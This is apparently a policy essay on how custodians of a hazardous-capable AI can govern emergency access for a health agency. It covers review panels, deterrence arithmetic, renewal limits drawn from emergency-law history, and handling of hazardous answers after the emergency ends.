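The reviewers cannot judge the agency's use of the AI without reading its hazardous outputs, and any reviewer might leak one. If three virologists at the agency read the outputs and two reviewers then read them, the number of people who could leak them rises from three to five.

The custodians can keep this number down by having only the two virologists on the review panel read the answers, in the same isolated computing environment that the agency used. The two would describe any problems to the rest of the panel in general terms. Giving the job to the outside virologist who checked the answers before the agency saw them would add no new readers, but that virologist would be reviewing their own decisions. The extra risk of a leak from using the two panel members is therefore probably worth accepting.

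The public cannot see the evidence. In some past years, the Investigatory Powers Commissioner wrote separately to the Prime Minister about details too sensitive to publish. The custodians could similarly publish a summary and send the full findings to a body that can keep them secret.

Even a reviewer who has read the full record may not be able to tell why someone asked a question. A vaccine designer might ask which mutations would help a virus evade immunity, because a good vaccine should protect against those variants too. Someone who wanted to make the virus more dangerous could ask the same question.

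Auditors can look at what the agency did before and after asking its question. If it had said it needed to choose between vaccine candidates, and tested some of them the following week, it has a good explanation for asking. If it never used the answer, its plans may have changed, or it may have wanted the answer for something else. This evidence is far from conclusive, since a patient attacker could run real vaccine tests as cover.

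British police faced a similar problem when an anonymous caller told a journalist where to find an explosive device. The police wanted phone records to identify the caller, who could have been a journalist's source or a criminal passing on a warning. IPCO decided to treat the caller as a source, so the application needed approval from a Judicial Commissioner, who granted it. The custodians could likewise give ambiguous questions the stricter review without first deciding whether the user meant harm.

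Reviewers should also expect to find many innocent mistakes. MI5 recorded 43 errors in 2023 and 113 in 2024 involving bulk personal datasets, which are large collections of information about individuals. The increase came after MI5 tightened its checks on the reasons staff gave for examining the data, and most of the errors were typing mistakes. If the custodians' reviewers find more errors than in the previous year, the cause may be stricter checking.

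### Who chooses the reviewers?

Custodians who choose and pay their own reviewers could get a favourable finding without altering the log. They could pick a friendly scientist, give the reviewer too little time, or exclude an awkward document as irrelevant.

An official watchdog can depend on the people it oversees for its funding. The Home Secretary sets IPCO's budget, and the Home Office issues some of the warrants that the commissioners review. For 2025/26 the budget was £15.31 million, about 4% less than the year before. There is no sign that this affected any decision on a warrant, but IPCO warned that further cuts could lead to fewer or less thorough inspections.

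Reviewers also need the power to demand documents. During an inspection in November 2023, IPCO learned of Foreign Office assessments cited in applications for certain overseas operations, and asked to see them. The Foreign Secretary refused in July 2024, saying they were outside IPCO's remit. It was the first such refusal by any public authority. The commissioner disagreed and used his legal powers to request them formally, and a new Foreign Secretary released them that September. Without those powers, he might never have seen them. The custodians' rules should likewise say that the reviewer decides which documents are relevant.

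The hospital example in Dekker and colleagues has several auditors who work independently, including the hospital's own auditor, a government authority and a patients' union representative. Each has different reasons for looking, so a mistake that suits one may not suit the others. The AI's custodians could let a foreign health authority and a scientific academy each appoint a reviewer. They should agree on the appointments and set aside the funding before any emergency, and give up the power to dismiss a reviewer whose findings they dislike.

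### When review discourages misuse

A review cannot take back an answer, so much of its value depends on whether it discourages misuse in the first place. Let *g* be what a user expects to gain from misusing the channel, *p* the chance that someone catches and punishes them, and *L* what the punishment would cost them. Review deters a user who weighs these up when

*p* × *L* > *g*

A user caught misusing emergency access still keeps the whole gain. Deterrence depends on how likely users think they are to be caught, so a review they have never heard of does not deter them.

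The researcher with a grant deadline could save ten working days, or two weeks, by calling a routine question urgent. If the penalty is losing access to the AI for a year, review deters the researcher as long as *p* is above 2/52, or about 4%. This is a low threshold, but the Australian clinics that did not read their logs would have struggled to meet it.

Even if a reviewer reads every question, *p* can be low, because the reviewer must also recognise the misuse and prove it, and somebody must then impose the penalty. If the reviewer recognises half of all misuse and can prove half of what they recognise, and the custodians impose a penalty in one proven case in five, *p* is only 5%. Imposing the penalty can easily be the weakest step. FBI lawyers knew about the exigent letters for more than two years before the inspector general's first report ended their use.

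The custodians could make up for a low *p* with a harsher penalty, but this would also frighten honest users. Suppose reviewers wrongly condemn 2% of honest invocations, and a condemned scientist loses a career they value at 1,000 weeks of work. A scientist then faces an expected loss of 20 weeks each time they use the channel honestly, and may gain nothing personally from doing so. Many scientists would hesitate to use it, even in a real outbreak.

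British law partly protects officials from this risk, because what they did before a commissioner refused the warrant remains lawful. The custodians could be similarly lenient with a scientist whose reasonable claim turned out to be wrong, and reserve severe penalties for users who lied, hid copies of answers, or used the outbreak to ask about something else. This would also make users more willing to report their own mistakes, which reviewers might otherwise miss.

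Review does not deter people who expect to escape punishment or don't care about it. If an impostor uses a stolen account, any penalty is likely to fall on the account's owner. The impostor's *L* is then zero, and raising *p* doesn't help. The same is true of an attacker who will be safely abroad before the review begins, or one who is willing to die. A government that controls the custodians may also assume that nobody can punish it. These users could do the most harm with a hazardous output. To stop them, the custodians must rely on checks before the AI releases an answer, and on closing the channel before it releases another.

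## How can emergency access be made to end?

When the outbreak subsides, the emergency declaration, the agency's login to the AI, and the agency's possession of the hazardous answers it received should all end. The custodians can vote to withdraw the declaration, and their server can close the login at a set time. Possession is much harder to end because people remember what they have read.

Emergency access can end while the emergency declaration stays in effect. In April 1980, while Iran was holding American hostages, President Carter issued an emergency order that restricted transactions with Iran. According to the Brennan Center's *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act* (2026), a later order revoked the restrictions in January 1981 but left the emergency in effect. If the AI's custodians did the same, they would close the agency's login but leave their declaration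 in effect. The agency could then regain access months later without having to show that there was still an emergency.

### Why a time limit can fail

Emergency access can be set to expire at a fixed time unless someone renews it. Australia, for example, limits emergency access to health records to five days. Expiry protects against someone forgetting to end access, but it does little if the people in charge keep renewing it.

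Suppose the agency's access lasts 30 days, and at the end of each term the custodians renew it with probability *r*. The average number of terms is

1 + *r* + *r*² + … = 1 / (1 − *r*)

so access lasts 30 / (1 − *r*) days on average. If *r* is 0.5, that is 60 days. If *r* is 0.9, it is 300 days, and there is a 28% chance that access will still be open after 12 renewals, or nearly a year.

Shorter terms may not shorten access much. If the custodians approve nine renewals in ten whatever the term, cutting the term from 30 days to 15 halves the average duration of access, from 300 days to 150. But they may be renewing because the outbreak is still going on, and an outbreak is more likely to last another 15 days than another 30. In that case, a 90% chance of renewal every 30 days is equivalent to about 95% every 15 days, and the average duration only falls to 292 days. To shorten access, the custodians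 have to make renewal harder to get.

### Emergencies that presidents renew every year

Congress passed the National Emergencies Act in 1976 to stop emergency powers from lasting indefinitely. Under the Act, an emergency lapses after a year unless the President renews it, and each house of Congress must consider every six months whether to end it. The original Act also let Congress end an emergency at any time by a majority vote in both houses, and the President could not veto that decision.

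The yearly limit has had little effect, because presidents renew emergencies routinely. Carter declared the first Iran emergency in November 1979, and Iran released the hostages on the day Ronald Reagan took office in January 1981. Yet Reagan and every president since have renewed the emergency every year, according to Little (2025). The latest renewal on the Brennan Center's June 2026 list was in November 2025. If every renewal had been a real decision with a 90% chance of approval, the emergency would have had less than a 1% chance of lasting through all 46.

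The number of emergencies has also grown. *National Emergencies, and More from CRS* (Aftergood, 2019) reports 30 in force in February 2019. Little puts the figure at around 40 in January 2025, and the Preamble's *Forty-Eight Emergencies and Counting* has since reported 48.

These renewals are not necessarily abuses, because many of the emergencies provide the legal basis for economic sanctions, and a president who wants to keep the sanctions has to renew the emergency. But a policy that has lasted more than 46 years is no longer a response to a sudden event, and Congress could have put it into ordinary law.

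Congress lost its easiest way of ending an emergency in 1983, when the Supreme Court held in *INS v. Chadha* that Congress cannot overrule the executive by a vote that bypasses the President. Congress amended the National Emergencies Act in 1985, and a resolution to end an emergency is now subject to the President's veto. In 2019 majorities in both houses voted to end President Trump's emergency at the Mexican border, but Trump vetoed the resolution and Congress lacked the two-thirds majorities needed to override him. A president can now keep an emergency going with the support of just over a third of one house, whereas the original 1976 Act required at least half.

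An AI's custodians could make a similar mistake by requiring four of their seven votes to close the emergency channel. Access would then continue whenever they were divided, distracted or unable to meet. If they instead require four votes to keep the channel open, it will close in those situations.

### Ninety days at a time

The US Energy Department's emergency orders show that a much shorter limit can fail in the same way. Section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act lets the department order power plants to run during a war or an electricity emergency. In 2015, Congress limited these orders to 90 days, according to the Niskanen Center, a think tank.

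The main owner of the J.H. Campbell coal plant in Michigan planned to close it on 31 May 2025. Eight days before that date, the Department of Energy ordered the plant to remain available for 90 more days. The department's *DOE Order No. 202-26-39* (2026), issued in August, lists this order and four later ones, and adds another 90 days. Its *2026 DOE 202(c) Orders* (2026) shows a seventh order, which runs until 12 February 2027. By then, the orders will have kept the plant available for 630 days, although each order can last no more than 90.

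Many of the department's other emergency orders do end. In October 2026, PJM, which operates the grid in the mid-Atlantic region, asked for an order that lasted four days. The department lists no such request for Campbell. Of the 39 events for which the department used the power between 2000 and October 2026, 23 involved the weather, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Power Act* (2026). A heatwave ends by itself, and the grid operator can see when it has ended. For Campbell, the department cited the threat of outages and the electricity needs of data centres, according to Grist's *A federal judge just told Trump there's no ‘emergency'*. These concerns have no obvious end date, so the department can use them to justify any number of renewals.

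Three states and several environmental groups sued. On 11 September 2026 a federal appeals court ruled unanimously that no emergency had existed under the law, which it called "a narrow, last-resort backstop". By then, keeping the plant open had cost about $259 million, according to CBS News' *Federal court rejects Trump order keeping west Michigan coal plant open*.

But Greene (2026) points out in *Michigan Coal Ruling Limits Federal Emergency Power* that the court annulled only the first order and did not order the plant to close. That order had expired more than a year before the ruling. Two months after the ruling, the department issued its seventh order. The judges' reasoning may well invalidate the later orders too, but each can expire before a court rules on it.

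The 90-day limit applied to each order, not to the total. An AI's custodians should therefore cap the total days of emergency access an agency can have for one outbreak, however many times it applies. If the reviewer decides there was no emergency in the first term, any later term based on the same facts should end as well.

### Ackerman's rising majorities

Ackerman (2004), in *The Emergency Constitution*, proposed to make each renewal harder than the last. He was writing after the attacks of 11 September 2001 about a government that detains suspects without the usual evidence. He thought the government might need such a power briefly to prevent a second attack and reassure the public, but would be tempted to keep it. His steps are as follows:

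| Stage | Who must agree | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Declaration | The executive alone | One week, or two at most if the legislature is not in session |
| First approval | A majority of the legislature | Two or three months |
| First extension | 60% | Two months |
| Second extension | 70% | Two months |
| Every later extension | 80% | Two months each |

After six or seven months, slightly more than a fifth of the legislators could end the emergency. Ackerman thought that in a society with many parties and interests, 80% support would not last unless terrorists kept carrying out devastating attacks. The rising requirement would therefore put the emergency "on the path to extinction".

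A simple majority could not be relied on to end an emergency. Israel has been under an official state of emergency since its creation. As Ackerman notes, an emergency there can last no more than a year, but parliament can renew it by a simple majority as often as it likes. He also expected governing parties to use an emergency to win elections by telling voters to unite behind them. If the government needed the opposition's votes to extend the emergency, it could not so easily present itself as the country's only saviour.

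The rising vote threshold should also affect how officials behave from the start. An executive that will need 70% of the vote in a few months has a reason to use its powers sparingly. Legislators who dislike the emergency can vote for it while people are frightened, then vote against it later and point to their earlier support. In Ackerman's example, they end the emergency with a vote of 79 to 21.

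The obvious objection is that a minority could end a response that people still need. To estimate that risk, suppose that each of the AI's seven custodians has an 80% chance of supporting any given renewal, independently of the others, and that each term lasts 30 days. Ackerman's 60% and 70% thresholds would both require five of the seven votes, and his 80% threshold would require six.

| Votes needed for each renewal | Average duration | Chance of lasting six months |
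|---|---|---|
| Four every time | 900 days | 84% |
| Five, then five, then six every time | 107 days | 14% |

The rising requirement cuts the average duration by almost 90%. But if the outbreak lasts six months, as the Ebola outbreak of 2026 did, access would probably close before the outbreak ended, even though most custodians wanted to keep access open. In practice, custodians would tend to vote the same way each time, so the results would depend more on who they were than on chance.

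How much this matters depends on what happens when the emergency power ends. A government that loses its emergency power to detain suspects goes back to the ordinary criminal law, which Ackerman considered inadequate just after an attack but good enough later. A health agency that loses emergency access can go through normal approval, and if it applied at the start, it need not lose access at all.

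Officials could also evade the rising majorities by declaring a new emergency, which would reset the requirement to a simple majority. Each of the orders to the Campbell plant had its own number, and a health agency could similarly describe a new variant as a new outbreak. The custodians can treat any request about the same disease as an extension unless someone other than the agency, such as the reviewer, finds that the facts have changed. But people will disagree about borderline cases, and a real new emergency might need a larger majority than it should.

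Ackerman raised two other problems with his own proposal. The first is that officials who have an elaborate emergency procedure may use it for middling crises: "If you build it, they will come". He replied that terrorist attacks were likely to recur too often for courts to manage by slowly correcting their mistakes, and that the rising majorities would limit overuse. The second is that an executive that needs more and more votes has more reason to hide its errors, so he wanted the legislature's minority to control information. The custodians could do the equivalent by giving any member who opposes a renewal full access to the log before the vote.

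### Comparisons between countries

Studies comparing emergency powers in many countries suggest that broad or easily invoked powers are associated with worse outcomes, but they do not isolate the effect of renewal rules.

*Emergencies* (2022), by the economists Bjørnskov and Voigt, examines whether emergency provisions, which nine in ten constitutions contain, help governments cope with natural disasters. The more advantages a constitution gave the executive in an emergency, the more people died in a disaster of a given severity. The economists did not expect this, and thought the most plausible explanation was that governments use disasters as a pretext to gain power. They also found that basic human rights suffered more where emergencies were easier to declare.

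Natural disasters are useful for this kind of study because governments do not cause them to gain power. The result is still a correlation, however. Countries that give their executives broad powers may also have weaker hospitals or more fragile buildings, and researchers can adjust only for the differences they can measure.

An analysis by Bjørnskov and Voigt found that governments declare more emergencies over natural disasters when declaring one is easier, but found no such increase for political turmoil. An outbreak is closer to a natural disaster, so making emergency access easy to trigger would probably lead to more declarations.

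*When Democracy has a Fever* (Lührmann and Rooney, 2019) studied 60 democracies between 1974 and 2016 and found that they were 59% more likely to decline under a state of emergency than without one. According to Good Authority's *Trump declared a controversial state of emergency that can erode democracy*, this figure accounts for factors such as economic development and inequality. A 2020 revision, *Autocratization by Decree*, covered the same countries and years but put the figure at 75%, so the exact size of the effect evidently depends on the method.

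Both percentages are relative increases. If a democracy normally had a 4% chance of starting to decline in a given year, an emergency would be associated with a chance of 6.4% or 7%. Leaders who already want to weaken democracy may also be more likely to declare emergencies, in which case the emergency is partly a symptom of decline. Hungary's democracy, for example, began to deteriorate rapidly in 2010, according to the Israel Democracy Institute, ten years before its pandemic emergency. The 2019 paper's title allows for this by comparing an emergency to a fever, which is a sign of illness that can also make the patient worse.

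*Unconstitutional States of Emergency* examined 853 declarations and classified 115 (13%) as unlawful. Awkwardly for Ackerman, declarations were more likely to be unconstitutional in countries that required a second chamber of parliament to approve them. Perhaps leaders who face a difficult vote are tempted to skip it. The finding could also be nearly automatic, since governments can break an approval rule only where one exists. Custodians who make renewals harder should still expect some pressure to bypass the vote, and their server should block further access without the signatures.

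### How Britain and Hungary ended their pandemic powers

A law can end emergency powers on a fixed date, require a vote at fixed intervals, or let them continue until the emergency is over. During the COVID-19 pandemic, Britain used the first two methods and Hungary began with the third.

Parliament passed the Coronavirus Act in March 2020. Most of its temporary powers were due to expire after two years, although ministers could extend individual powers by up to six months at a time. The House of Commons also had to vote every six months on whether to keep them. If it voted against, ministers had 21 days to end them.

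The House of Commons never voted to end the temporary powers. It had to keep or reject them all together, so a member who objected to one power could remove it only by voting to end sick pay rules and remote court hearings as well. The expiry date was more effective than the votes, because most of the remaining powers lapsed in March 2022 and ministers extended only a few. Parliament later put remote hearings into permanent law.

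However, the government had imposed most of England's lockdown restrictions under a different law, the Public Health (Control of Disease) Act 1984, which has no expiry date, so that power remained after the Coronavirus Act ended. Custodians who set a time limit on the emergency channel should likewise check that an agency cannot get the same answers through another exception.

On 30 March 2020, Hungary's parliament passed a law that let Prime Minister Viktor Orbán rule by decree indefinitely, according to V-Dem's *Pandemic Backsliding*. In May 2022, Orbán declared a new emergency because of Russia's war in Ukraine. Erkul Dayanc (2026) reports in *Hungary ends state of emergency imposed during pandemic, Ukraine war* that the government issued more than 170 decrees under the new emergency. Some of the decrees were difficult or almost impossible to justify by the war, according to a Hungarian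 news site cited in Topky.sk's *Stav núdze sa v Maďarsku skončil, časť opatrení zakotvili do legislatívy*.

Rule by decree in Hungary lasted six years, apart from a short break. It ended on 14 May 2026, a month after Orbán lost an election, although the war was still going on. When the end of emergency powers depends on an event, whoever decides whether the event has happened has a lot of power, and in Hungary the government that held the powers made that decision.

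Even Hungary's new government found it hard to end the state of emergency. Péter Magyar, the incoming prime minister, led a party that had criticised it, but after winning he asked the outgoing government to extend it to the end of May. About 160 decrees were still in force, and letting them all lapse at once risked legal chaos, according to Do Rzeczy's *Stan wyjątkowy na Węgrzech*. Parliament instead passed a law on 9 May that made some of them permanent, including limits on fuel prices and retail margins.

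In September, Hungary had still not fully phased out a separate emergency over migration. Euronews' *A migrációs vészhelyzet kivezetése lehet az uniós bírság megoldása* (2026) suggested that ending it might be the way to lift an EU fine of a million euros a day.

A fixed expiry date is the best of these methods for the agency's login, because it doesn't depend on anybody's judgment or courage. The custodians could also let certain events end access sooner, as long as no event can extend it. For example, access could close after 15 days, or earlier if laboratories find that the outbreak was a false alarm. A review partway through would also help, provided the custodians can block one kind of question without ending all access.

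### Handing over to normal approval

Hungary's decrees were hard to end because people had come to depend on them and nobody had prepared replacements. The agency might be in the same position after a fortnight, with vaccine trials that rely on further answers from the AI. Ending access suddenly could harm patients, so the custodians would feel strong pressure to renew it.

The custodians can keep emergency access short by starting the normal approval process at the same time. If an agency opens the emergency channel during an outbreak on Thursday evening, it could apply for normal approval on Friday morning and get a decision two weeks later. Emergency access would then need to last only 15 days, even if the outbreak lasted a year. The custodians could make the term non-renewable, as the Romans did with the six-month dictatorship. The agency would then keep its access under the ordinary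 rules if the custodians approved its application, and lose it if they refused.

Governments rarely have such a convenient replacement, because an emergency power usually lets them do something that ordinary law forbids. The custodians' channel only lets an agency do sooner what it might be allowed to do anyway. The custodians would then need Ackerman's rising majorities only if a disaster prevented them from finishing their review. In that case, they could allow one extension, with five votes instead of four.

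After two weeks of working with the agency, the custodians might treat normal approval as a formality and approve its application without reading it properly. Emergency access would then continue as ordinary access. Assigning the application to custodians who did not vote to open the emergency channel would reduce this risk. If four of the seven custodians voted to open it, the other three would be enough to examine the application but not to approve it.

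### What happens to the answers

The custodians cannot take back the answers the agency already has, but they can make a leak less likely by reducing the number of copies and readers.

The simplest measure is to require the agency to delete its copies of the answers. Suppose that each copy of a hazardous answer has a 1% chance of leaking in any year. If the agency keeps 20 copies for ten years, the chance of at least one leak is 87%. If it keeps only two copies for ten years, the chance is 18%, and if it deletes both after one year, the chance is 2%. These numbers are invented, but they show that deletion can be worthwhile even after people have read the answer.

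Nobody can prove that they have deleted everything. An agency can show an inspector an empty folder, but it cannot show that nobody has a photograph of the answer on their phone. Automatic backups may also keep copies that honest staff have forgotten. A duty to delete therefore works best against carelessness and does almost nothing to stop a reader who means to keep the answer.

The custodians also hold copies for the post-use review. When the review is finished, they could destroy the hazardous answers and keep the questions, the names of the readers and the hashes. But if investigators discovered misuse years later, as they did with the FBI's exigent letters, they could no longer see what the AI had told the agency. A reasonable compromise would be to keep one encrypted copy of the answers for a few years, with the key split between reviewers in different countries.

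If the agency's virologists can read hazardous answers only in a secure room or an isolated computing environment, they have no copies to delete afterwards, and the custodians can close the room or environment when access ends. This gives less protection when the answer is short enough to remember. Nobody is likely to memorise a coronavirus genome, which has about 30,000 letters, but a virologist could remember for life that changing two of those letters would make the virus spread faster.

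The agency also has to take some information out of the room for the answer to be useful. It may need to send a vaccine design to a manufacturer, and other laboratories can work out part of the design from a dose of the vaccine. The custodians can ask the agency to take the design without the explanation, but an expert may be able to reconstruct some of the reasoning from the design.

Readers can't forget the answer once they have seen it, so the custodians should at least know who they are. The custodians could keep a list of readers, each of whom agrees not to share the answer, to report any approach from outsiders, and to tell the custodians when they change jobs. If the answer leaks, investigators would have three people to interview instead of a whole ministry. The custodians could also give each reader a slightly different wording, which would help trace a copied document but not a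 paraphrase.

These duties would have to last much longer than the emergency and would become harder to enforce as people retire, move abroad, or fall out with their employers. A holder's government might order them to talk. A list of people who know something dangerous would also be valuable to a criminal, so the custodians would have to protect it as carefully as the answers.

Some answers will eventually stop being hazardous. Other scientists may publish the same finding, or a vaccine may protect most people against the virus it concerns. The custodians could then release the answer, which would free the holders from their duties and let other researchers check the work. Permanent secrecy would harm science and make it easier for an agency to hide what it had done.

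Unlike emergency access, this secrecy should not expire automatically. The agency can apply again if the custodians close its login too early, but the custodians cannot withdraw an answer once they publish it. They should therefore review each answer periodically, perhaps every five years, and keep it secret unless people who understand the science vote to release it. Those experts could still misjudge the danger, because a finding that looks harmless today might become hazardous when combined with a later discovery.
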